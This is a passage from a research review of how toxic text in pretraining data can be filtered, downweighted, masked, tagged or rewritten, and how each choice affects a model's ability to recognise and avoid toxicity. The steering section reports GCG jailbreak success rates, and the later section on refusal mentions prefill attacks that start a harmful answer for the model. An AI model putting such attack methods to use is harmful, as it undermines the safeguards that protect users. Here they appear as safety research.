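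Li and colleagues also tried sampling more mathematics instead of scaling the loss. Over most of the range they tested, scaling produced better combinations of the two scores. The exception was a mixture with equal amounts of each kind of text, which no reweighted model beat on both tests. Their explanation is that scaling in effect gives each kind of text its own learning rate, while sampling also changes how much of each the model reads. In a longer run on 240 billion tokens that included code, weights that adjusted automatically raised the GSM8K score from 29.72% to 46.78%. Most of these results come from a single run per setting.

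Loss weights don't always help this much. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that using them on synthetic tasks to imitate a different training distribution brought small to negligible gains.

Li and colleagues raised the weight of useful text but did not evaluate the effect on harmful content. No published experiment appears to have compared sampling toxic text less often with scaling down its loss during pretraining, so it is unknown which better preserves a model's ability to recognize such text.

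## How recognition changes with the amount of toxic text

The closest published evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train several models on different amounts of toxic text, all at full weight, and test each one.

### Filtering at five thresholds

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of C4 and of the Pile, a collection of books, research papers, code and web pages. They removed documents with Perspective scores above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.95 to 0.3. For C4, they also tried an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

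To measure identification, they fine-tuned each model to classify text and averaged the results over four test sets. To measure generation, they had each model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and other prompts about gender, race and religion, and scored the continuations with Perspective. The table compares each model with the one trained on all of C4. Changes in identification and generation are percentages of the full-C4 model's scores, and changes in question answering are in points.

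| Documents removed from C4 | Text left | Identification | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% | −2.7 |

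Filtering down to a threshold of 0.5 cut toxic generation by about a third and toxicity identification by less than 2%. The last step, to 0.3, reduced identification more, mostly on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The score on DynaHate's hardest test set fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The score on Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Fine-tuning on labelled examples may have made up for the missing text on the easier tests but not on the harder ones.

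The Pile showed the same pattern with smaller changes. At a threshold of 0.3, which left 60% of the text, identification fell by 2.7% and toxic generation by 31.1%. Differences of a point or less may be noise. For example, one DynaHate score rose from 86.1 to 86.9 when the C4 threshold fell from 0.7 to 0.5.

The filters also reduced the amount of training text. The lowest threshold removed 39% of C4, far more than any of the earlier estimates of how much of it is toxic. Even a threshold of 0.5 removed 24%, probably in part because Longpre and colleagues started from a version of C4 without the usual word-list filter. They say the loss in question answering may be due to the smaller amount of training data.

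The loss in identification is harder to explain that way. The same researchers also removed whole sources from the Pile, and removing academic papers, 13% of the text, left identification unchanged. Removing books, only 7% of the text, lowered it by 1.3%, and removing a web collection of the same size lowered it by 1.5%. Books and web pages contained the most toxic text, but they are also unusually varied, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of toxicity either.

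The inverse filter, which removes the least toxic text, gave the best toxicity identification on all four test sets. It removed 8% of the corpus, which raised the share of text with a toxicity score above 0.5 only from about 24% to 26%. That change seems unlikely to explain a 15.6% rise in toxic generation. In C4, highly toxic documents were longer than average and had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones, so the filter may have helped partly by removing short or poorly written pages.

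### Why rare concepts become entangled

A network often represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If it has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, some must share directions, which researchers call superposition. Changing the activations along a shared direction also affects unrelated concepts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggested that filtering makes this problem worse for toxicity, because a concept that rarely appears in training gets a less distinct direction.

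They defined the entanglement of concept *i* as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the direction is perpendicular to all the others. An entanglement of 1 means that it coincides with another direction or points exactly opposite to it.

To test the idea, they trained a tiny language model with only four dimensions on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source produced four distinct sequences, so the model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. However it arranges them, the highest entanglement can't be lower than

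$$\sqrt{\frac{12-4}{(12-1)\times 4}}\approx 0.43$$

Li and colleagues made one source scarcer than the other two and trained ten models on each mixture. Features from the common sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features from the scarce source were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward 0.8 as the researchers added more of that source.

This experiment varied how often a feature appeared. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), on which it builds, describes a small network that gives each feature its own weight in the loss:

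$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the true value of a feature, *x*′ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it, and *I*ᵢ is the weight. Depending on the weights and on how rare the features are, the network either doesn't represent a feature, stores it in a shared direction, or stores it in its own direction, with sharp transitions between these outcomes.

In the smallest example, two features compete for one dimension. Each is zero in some inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Suppose the first has weight 1 and the second has a smaller weight *I*. The network can store only the first feature, or it can store both as opposite directions, which causes errors only when both are active at once. Comparing the expected losses shows that storing both is better if the share of inputs in which each feature is active is below

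$$p<\frac{2I}{1+2.5\,I}$$

For a weight of 0.2 the limit is 27%, and for a weight of 0.01 it is about 2%. With a weight of 0, storing the second feature never benefits the network. Most concepts in language are active in much less than 2% of text, so this example suggests that a small positive weight would leave a concept entangled but still stored. The example is only a rough guide to real models, where thousands of features compete and a document's weight applies to everything in it.

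### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

Li and colleagues then trained full language models using OLMo-1B, an openly documented design with about one billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, so that 4chan made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data. The resulting datasets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, from different random starting values.

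The models became better at recognizing toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in their pretraining data rose. In one test, the researchers gave each model four worked examples and asked whether statements from Toxigen were toxic, and accuracy improved steadily with more 4chan text. The average score on eight standard benchmarks of general ability was 52% with no 4chan text and 51% with 25%.

Linear probes gave more direct evidence about what the models had learned. The researchers ran 8,960 Toxigen statements through the 0% and 25% models and fitted a separate probe to each attention head, using four fifths of the statements for training and the rest for testing. Average accuracy was higher in the 25% model by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

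That gain is small for such a large change in the data, but the 25% model also had more heads with especially high accuracy. This matters because some methods of controlling a model act only on its most accurate heads. Among the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, the researchers counted about 11 toxic ones for the 25% model and six for the model trained only on C4.

### Toxicity after post-training

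A model that represents toxicity more clearly might also be easier to steer away from toxic output. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) discusses a similar hypothesis, that models sometimes need to understand harmful behavior to resist it. Li and colleagues tested several ways of reducing toxicity after pretraining.

The simplest method was a prompt that told the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content. Another was activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes. The researchers used probes to find the 30 attention heads that best distinguished toxic from harmless text, then shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity at a weak, medium or strong setting. They used Perspective to rate the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100. To check for damage to general ability, they measured next-token loss on ordinary web text.

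| Treatment | 4chan share | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 0% | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 10% | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
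| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without the prompt or steering, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean one. With the prompt or any level of steering, it was the less toxic of the two on both tests. Weak steering lowered its Toxigen score from 49.5 to 16.3, but the clean model's only from 41.4 to 36.3.

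Strong steering damaged the 10% model more than the clean model. It raised the 10% model's loss by 0.61 (perplexity rose from about 14 to 25) and the clean model's by 0.28 (from about 13 to 18). Because the same setting affects the two models differently, it is fairer to compare them at settings that do similar damage.

On Toxigen, the 10% model with weak steering still had lower toxicity and a much lower loss than the clean model with strong steering. Its advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the two models had almost the same trade-off. The 10% model had a toxicity of 14.3 and a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, while the clean model had 13.3 and 2.88 with strong steering.

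The benefit of adding 4chan text peaked near 10%. With larger shares, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment, since it may depend on model size and the amount of data.

They also tried supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better answer in each pair. The table shows toxicity after each kind of training.

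| 4chan share | Fine-tuning, Toxigen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | DPO, Toxigen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, all the models were nearly equally toxic, so those pretrained on 4chan text lost their extra toxicity but had little advantage over the clean model. After DPO, the models with 10% or 15% 4chan text were much less toxic than the clean one, with almost no increase in loss. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary assistants, because DPO is a common way to train them and activation steering is not.

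Evidence about deliberate attacks is weaker. The researchers attacked the models with GCG, which searches for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, GCG succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. That 15-prompt gap could easily be due to chance, and steering had also reduced the 10% model's general ability more. Whether toxic pretraining text helps a model learn to refuse harmful requests is a separate question.

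### Controls for the amount of text

Neither experiment fully separates the effect of toxicity from that of having more or less text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models on a corpus designed to match the roughly 100 million words a child might hear by age 13. Classifiers flagged 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers trained one model without those sentences and, to control for the amount of text, another without an equal number of non-toxic ones.

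Removing the toxic sentences made the model clearly less likely to prefer stereotypes and slightly worse on tests of grammar and basic knowledge. Removing non-toxic sentences hurt performance by the same amount but reduced stereotyping less. The change in bias is therefore due to the toxicity of the removed text, and the loss in performance to the smaller corpus. This supports the suggestion that lost data contributed to Longpre's weaker question-answering results.

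Trhlik and colleagues didn't test whether their models could recognize toxic text. The models also fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, and the team recommends confirming promising results on larger models. Their control would be easy to add to a larger experiment on recognition.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator for 100,000 steps on different collections of images and tested it mostly with prompts designed to produce unsafe pictures. The experiment separates the share of unsafe material from its quantity.

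| Images in the collection | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000, with repeats | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000, with repeats | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The second and fourth models trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the fourth produced more unsafe pictures because those images made up a larger share of its data. The second and third had the same share of unsafe images but very different numbers of them, and their results did not differ significantly. Training for twice as long on a collection that was 0.6% unsafe also barely changed the rate of unsafe output, which was 18.4% after 100,000 steps and 18.8% after 200,000.

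This experiment comes closer than the others to varying a weight. To reach shares of 5% and 9.6% in the larger collections, Friedrich and colleagues repeated the same unsafe images, which is like sampling them about 4.3 and 8.6 times as often. The equivalence isn't exact because the repeats also changed the mix of categories. The 0.6% share is like sampling unsafe images at about half the original rate, and that model's unsafe output was roughly halfway between those of the models with 0% and 1.2%. So at these low shares, a partial weight reduced unsafe output roughly in proportion. The researchers measured only what the models generated, not what they could recognize.

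### From an amount to a weight

The 4chan experiment can be read as a test of sampling rates. Suppose a developer starts with a corpus that is 25% 4chan text and samples that text less often, while keeping all the clean text. The formula for effective share from the first section gives these rates:

| Share of 4chan text after sampling | Sampling rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
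| 15% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 25% | 1 |

If training makes a single pass, each of these corpora has the same composition as one that Li and colleagues used. In their experiments, sampling about a third of the toxic text made the model easiest to steer away from toxicity, easier than removing the text or keeping all of it.

Few developers start with so much toxic text. In the example corpus from the first section, a weight of 0.2 gives an effective share of about 1%. The experiment didn't reach shares that low, because even the models without 4chan posts trained on C4, which contains some toxic pages. Its results therefore can't show how much recognition falls, if at all, as the share drops from 2% to zero.

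Longpre's filters removed more toxic text, but they first removed the documents that scored highest for toxicity. Random sampling would have kept a few documents of every kind, including the most blatant. A model trained on the filtered data may therefore recognize toxic text less well than one trained on a random sample with the same amount of it.

The effect of a partial weight also depends on whether recognition is determined by the share of toxic text or the number of examples. For facts, the number seems to matter. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. It tested when a single linear formula could turn a model's representation of one name in a relation, such as "France", into its representation of the other, "Paris". This usually became possible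 once the paired names in a relation had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for a model with seven billion parameters and 4,000 times for one with one billion. It made no difference whether a model reached that number early or late in training.

If toxic concepts behave the same way, large models may need only a small share of toxic text to learn to recognize them. The most toxic model in the 4chan experiment was trained on about 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan posts. If only 0.1% of Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens were toxic, that would be about four times as much toxic text. How often a model generates toxic text might still depend on the share, as generation did in the image experiment. If so, a developer could reduce toxic generation by lowering the weight of toxic text and lose little recognition, but no one has tested this in language models.

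Rare kinds of abuse would be at greater risk of going unrecognized. If a coded insult appears 5,000 times in a corpus, sampling at a rate of 0.2 leaves about 1,000 examples. That would be too few for the smaller model if the threshold for facts also applied to insults. Merullo and colleagues counted only examples at full weight, so their thresholds don't indicate whether keeping all 5,000 examples and scaling down their loss would be enough.

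The benefits of 4chan text may have causes other than its toxicity, since adding it also gave the models more tokens, a more informal style and a new source. Li and colleagues compared the models' general knowledge after the same number of tokens, and MMLU scores ranged only from 31.2% to 32.8%. They report no such comparison for recognition or steering. The posts came from 4chan's politics board, where users often discuss the minority groups that Toxigen covers, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the subject. Training a model on an equal amount of non-toxic forum text, such as harmless Reddit posts, would help to separate these explanations.

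No one appears to have repeated either language model experiment at a larger scale. Both used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the 4chan models were trained on about a thousandth as many tokens as Beam. The best share of toxic text for a current model could therefore be well below 10%.

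## Tests of treatments between keeping and removing

A developer can also give toxic text a weight between 0 and 1, mark it, mask its loss, penalize the model for predicting it, or rewrite it. Researchers have tried each of these, but only one experiment below gave toxic text a partial weight, and it didn't measure how well the model recognized such text.

### Five ways to use a toxicity score

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to prevent three kinds of output: toxic text, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide.

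Software gave each sentence, or each line of code, a reward *R*. For toxicity, *R* was minus the probability of toxicity estimated by Detoxify, an open classifier, so it ranged from −1 to 0. For the other tasks, *R* was minus the number of personal details or style violations per character.

In ordinary training, a sentence adds the losses ℓ of its tokens to the total. The five alternatives change what it adds:

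$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Filtering:}\quad &\textstyle\sum_j \ell_j \ \text{ if } \bar R>t,\ \text{ otherwise } 0\\
\text{Reward-weighted regression:}\quad &\textstyle e^{R/\beta}\sum_j \ell_j\\
\text{Advantage-weighted regression:}\quad &\textstyle \alpha\sum_j e^{(R-V_j)/\beta}\,\ell_j+(1-\alpha)\sum_j (V_j-R)^2\\
\text{Unlikelihood:}\quad &\textstyle\sum_j \ell_j \ \text{ if } R>t,\ \text{ otherwise } -\alpha\sum_j\log(1-p_j)\\
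\text{Conditional training:}\quad &\textstyle \ell_{\text{marker}}+\sum_j \ell_j
\end{aligned}$$

Filtering drops every document whose average reward is at or below a threshold *t*. Korbak and colleagues repeated the remaining documents until the model had processed the full 3.32 billion tokens, so the filtered model trained for as long as the others.

The two regression methods weight each sentence by its reward. In the advantage-weighted version, the model also learns to estimate the reward, and a sentence gets more weight if its reward exceeds the estimate (*V*).

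Unlikelihood training penalizes the model for giving probability to the tokens of a bad sentence, and the penalty grows with the probability. With α = 1, the penalty is 2.3 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01.

Conditional training keeps all the text at full weight but puts a marker before each sentence to label it good or bad. Developers then start the model's output with the marker for good text.

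### A soft weight that hardly varied

The factor *e*^(*R*/β) is a soft weight. For toxicity, it equals 1 when the classifier gives a sentence zero probability of being toxic, and it falls as that probability rises. A smaller β makes it fall faster.

| Probability of toxicity | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.4 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.007 |
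| 1 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.00005 |

In reward-weighted regression, Korbak and colleagues used β = 1 for toxicity, so even the most blatant abuse kept a weight of 0.37. If 5% of the text were certainly toxic and the rest certainly harmless, this weighting would reduce the toxic share to 1.9%. They used β = 10 for personal information and code. A 100-character sentence with two personal details then has a weight of 0.998, almost the same as the weight of 1 in ordinary training.

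Both weighted methods reduced undesirable output only slightly, while filtering ranked first or second on every task. The weighted methods also appeared to damage the models' abilities, but the cause is unclear. The table gives average scores after fine-tuning on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

| Pretraining objective | Toxicity experiment | Personal-information experiment |
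|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| No pretraining | 53.4 | 53.4 |

In the toxicity experiment, reward-weighted regression scored only about five points more than no pretraining at all. But both weighted models used batches of 1,024 sequences, while all the others used 64, so the weighted models made only a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens. In the personal-information experiment, every model used batches of 64, and most of the gap disappeared. The low scores were probably due more to the batch size than to the weights.

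This experiment is therefore weak evidence against soft downweighting. A weight of 0.37 can reduce the odds of a toxic sentence by at most a factor of 2.7, and the researchers didn't report a toxicity run with the usual batch size and a much lower weight.

### Marking text instead of weighting it

Conditional training worked far better. Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and scored them with Detoxify. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Detoxify had also labelled the training text, so the scores can miss the same kinds of toxic text that the labels missed, as when Perspective is used for both labelling and scoring.

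They also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, as a rough guide to general ability. Conditional training gave the best combination of low toxicity and closeness to GPT-3. Filtering was competitive on toxicity, but in the tests on personal information and code it moved the model further from GPT-3 than any other method.

To test how easily the models could be prompted into producing toxic text, the researchers had another language model write increasingly effective prompts over ten rounds. Responses to the most effective prompt had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for the conditional one and 0.008 for the one trained with unlikelihood. However, the unlikelihood model was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. All the models' responses became more toxic over the rounds, with no clear sign of leveling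 off.

The markers change the context from which the model predicts. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 documents with the same neutral opening continued with abuse. If the markers are accurate, an ideal model given that opening never continues with abuse after the marker for good text and always does after the marker for bad text. With the good marker, its output matches that of an ideal model trained after hard removal, but it has trained on all 1,000 documents at full weight.

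Conditional training also worked better when it started early. On personal information, using the markers throughout pretraining gave a final score of 0.0013, while introducing them halfway through gave 0.0018.

A marker can be a document's web address instead of a toxicity label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on documents together with their web addresses. Starting the output with Wikipedia's address reduced the toxicity of their text more than it did for a model with ordinary pretraining.

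*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) examines whether a model should also learn to predict the marker. Masking the loss on the marker left a model markedly safer after later fine-tuning on risky advice, but the reason is still unclear.

Yuan and colleagues' experiment also favored marking over masking, though it used wrong tokens instead of toxic ones. Their flag changed only how the model used a wrong token to predict later text, because the model predicted each token before it read the flag. Korbak's markers come before the sentence, so they affect both how the model predicts the sentence and how it uses the sentence to predict later text.

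Korbak and colleagues used GLUE, which tests skills such as judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They didn't test recognition of toxic text, so their results show only that conditional training did little harm to general language understanding.

### Keeping toxic text as context only

A model trained with markers still learns to write toxic text. Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves it open to attack, especially if anyone can download the model and manipulate the markers. Their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), is meant to avoid teaching the model to write such text. One version masks the loss on toxic tokens, and the other applies the unlikelihood penalty to them.

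In both versions, the toxic tokens remain in the model's input, so training it to predict a moderator's reply can also train it to recognize the preceding insult. If the model predicts the reply poorly, the gradient passes back through attention and adjusts the parameters that produced its representation of the insult.

The effect of the loss weight is visible in the gradient for the representation *h* of a toxic token at position *k*. If toxic tokens have a loss weight of *w* and harmless ones a weight of 1, then

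$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k}=\sum_{\substack{i>k\\ \text{harmless}}}\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_k}+w\sum_{\substack{i>k\\ \text{toxic}}}\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_k}$$

leaving out the division by total weight. Ordinary training sets *w* to 1, and masking sets it to 0, which leaves only the first sum.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on OLMo-1B, whose training corpus, Dolma, had already gone through a toxicity filter. From a late checkpoint, they repeated the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining, replacing about 5% of the text with 212 million tokens from Reddit. All the Reddit documents had failed Dolma's toxicity filter, though many of their sentences were harmless. A classifier sorted the sentences into three groups.

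| Model | Harmless sentences (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) | Perplexity on new harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo-1B | Absent | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Harmless Reddit only | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Masked | Masked | 17.14 |
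| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Penalized | 17.91 |

The researchers trained each of the four new models three times, then tested recognition of toxic text by fitting linear probes to the models' last layers. Both SLUNG models had a higher AUROC than the model with ordinary training on all the Reddit text, which also produced by far the most toxic output. The original OLMo produced the least toxic output but had the lowest AUROC.

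The model whose Reddit data contained only harmless sentences is the closest to hard removal, and it recognized toxicity no better than the original. Exposure to Reddit therefore doesn't explain the gain from masking, although the masked model's data included more than twice as much Reddit text. Toxic and possibly toxic sentences made up less than 3% of the 4 billion tokens, so a small share of such text late in training was enough to improve recognition.

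By contrast, models trained on data filtered to remove medical text could still recognize the subject. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to recognize because it shares words with harmless text.

Neither version of SLUNG raised perplexity on new text from Dolma. All four new models had a perplexity of 10.82 or 10.83. The unlikelihood penalty did make the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, probably because it also discouraged the forum's style. The penalty is more sensitive than masking to a classifier's mistakes, since it teaches the model to avoid any harmless sentence the classifier flags. The researchers therefore penalized only the definitely toxic sentences.

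After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, recognition improved in every model, and the SLUNG models still had the best trade-off between recognition and toxic output. In a smaller experiment with 1 billion training tokens, Wang and colleagues varied the toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. As the amount of toxic text increased, recognition improved under both ordinary training and masking, but toxic output rose much less with masking. They ran each setting only once.

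### Learning about people without naming them

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo-1B on short descriptions of invented authors, masking or penalizing the authors' names but training normally on everything else. They then asked the model questions about the authors and used GPT-4o to grade the answers.

| Model | Answers that name an author | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
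| Original OLMo-1B | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often copied the name from the question. With the names masked, the model usually wrote "he" or "she" instead. It still learned many of the facts, but it gave fewer fully correct answers than the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

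The result shows that a model can use a masked token to retrieve information without readily writing that token, though it may still be able to write it. *Surprise Masking* (2026), which applies loss masking to private data, notes that masked tokens stay visible as context, so a measured drop in leaks doesn't formally guarantee privacy.

### Weights below zero

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing a range of weights on toxic tokens. They used influence functions, which estimate how a small increase in a training example's weight would change a model's behavior. They scored each token by how much it would raise the probability of toxic text compared with harmless text, then selected about 2% of the tokens, including the immediate neighbors of high-scoring ones.

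Their training loss is

$$L=-\sum_{\text{other}}\log p_j+\lambda\sum_{\text{selected}}\log p_j$$

Setting λ to 0 masks the selected tokens. Setting it to 1 gives them a weight of −1, so training lowers their probability. Coalson and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2, or weights from 0 to −2. The table shows results for a 410-million-parameter model trained for four passes over 1 billion tokens.

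| Treatment | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (weight 1) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 20.80 |
| Removal with a word list | 0.44 | 0.42 | 20.61 |
| Removal with Detoxify | 0.36 | 0.33 | 20.60 |
| Weight 0 on selected tokens | 0.30 | 0.26 | 20.78 |
| Weight −1 on selected tokens | 0.14 | 0.09 | 21.88 |

Masking the selected tokens reduced toxicity more than using Detoxify to delete whole passages, even though Detoxify also scored the output. This advantage may come from better selection as well as from masking, because the two methods selected different text.

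When λ exceeded 1, training broke down and the model repeated tokens endlessly. The shape of the penalty probably contributed. The penalty in *IF-GUIDE* pushes down an unwanted token's score with a force proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the token, so the force approaches its maximum as the token becomes less likely. Unlikelihood uses a force proportional to *p*, which fades as *p* falls. When *p* is 0.01, the force is 0.99 times the chosen strength in *IF-GUIDE* and 0.01 times the chosen strength in unlikelihood.

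Coalson and colleagues compared a larger model's activations on toxic and harmless prompts to find a toxicity direction. In the model with the penalty, moving the activations toward toxicity had no effect, but moving them the other way made the output extremely toxic. The model therefore still represented toxic and harmless prompts somewhat differently, but this doesn't show how accurately it could tell them apart, which the study didn't measure.

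### Rewriting the text

A developer can also replace toxic passages with cleaner versions. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each text, aiming to keep its meaning. Where a smaller model fine-tuned on hate speech strongly favors a word, the software makes the main model less likely to use it. The software produces several versions at different levels of randomness and keeps the one with the best average of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

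Researchers rewrote a collection of hate speech and fine-tuned existing models on the result. For GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on the kinds of abuse the collection covered, compared with 0.42 for the best competing method. On prompts about disability, which the rewritten text didn't cover, toxicity probability fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

An instruction to rewrite politely lowered toxicity probability only to 0.48 by itself. Adding the warning model in the same test lowered it to 0.26.

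Rewriting made the models' own writing less fluent and much more repetitive. The perplexity of GPT2-XL's output rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and the variety of its three-word sequences fell by about half. The model's MMLU score dropped by only one point. LLaMA2-7B, a larger model, lost about two points on MMLU, and the perplexity of its output more than doubled.

Rewriting also removes the examples a model would need to recognize the original wording. It may keep a prejudiced claim while deleting the slurs that made it easy to spot. Shao and colleagues warn that people could misuse the method to disguise harmful text. They didn't compare rewriting with deletion or test whether models could recognize the original wording. They also used models that had already completed pretraining, so the results don't show what a model would learn if its pretraining data contained the rewritten versions instead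 of the originals.

### Weighting sentences or whole documents

No published study appears to have varied the weight given to toxic text between 0 and 1 and measured how well the model recognizes such text. The existing results are more informative about weighting toxic sentences than about weighting the documents that contain them.

Wang's masked model and ordinarily trained model are the two ends of the range of sentence weights, *w* = 0 and *w* = 1. Both recognized toxicity better than the model that read only harmless Reddit text, so a sentence weight of 0.2 would probably preserve recognition too. It would probably also allow more toxic output than masking, because expected maximum toxicity nearly doubled between a weight of 0 and a weight of 1 in Coalson's experiment.

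Lowering a document's weight also reduces the influence of the harmless replies that teach the model what the toxic sentences mean. A weight near zero is close to deletion, and the models trained without the toxic Reddit text were the worst at recognizing toxicity. Wang's results therefore don't show how low the weight can go before recognition suffers.

The two kinds of weight also lead to different replies. In the earlier example of 1,000 threads that open with the same insult, a weight of 0.2 on every thread left the probability of a moderator's reply at 10%. A weight of 0.2 on the abusive sentences alone raises the probability to 36%, because the moderator's words keep their full weight. Masking those sentences raises it to 100%. Real models won't match these figures, but a developer whose classifier reliably finds the toxic sentences has good reason to weight those sentences instead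 of the whole thread.

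## Whether models still refuse properly

The main objection to deleting harmful text is that a model must recognize a harmful request to decline it, and it learns to recognize such requests from examples. In the blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), Wu discusses the choice between filtering and later training for a model meant to oppose racism. Rathi and Radford cite the post for the intuition that it is better to teach a model the dangerous material and then how to respond.

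Neither half of the argument is certain. A model can decline a request without recognizing any harm in it, for instance if it declines everything unfamiliar. Recognizing harm may not be enough either, since many assistants that refuse almost every direct harmful request will comply if an attacker writes the first few words of the answer. Post-training usually provides examples of harmful requests too, paired with refusals.

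A harmful request can also look unlike toxic text. A polite request for instructions on forging a prescription contains no insults, so training on abusive text may not help a model refuse it. In the 4chan experiment, toxic pretraining text made models easier to steer and to correct with DPO, but it did not clearly protect them against attacks that used harmful requests.

### Rewriting, refusals and tags

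In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested the argument more directly. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models, mainly on educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, along with mathematics, programming questions and synthetic text. Two classifiers gave each web text a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The researchers used the higher score, accepting more false positives to miss fewer harmful texts.

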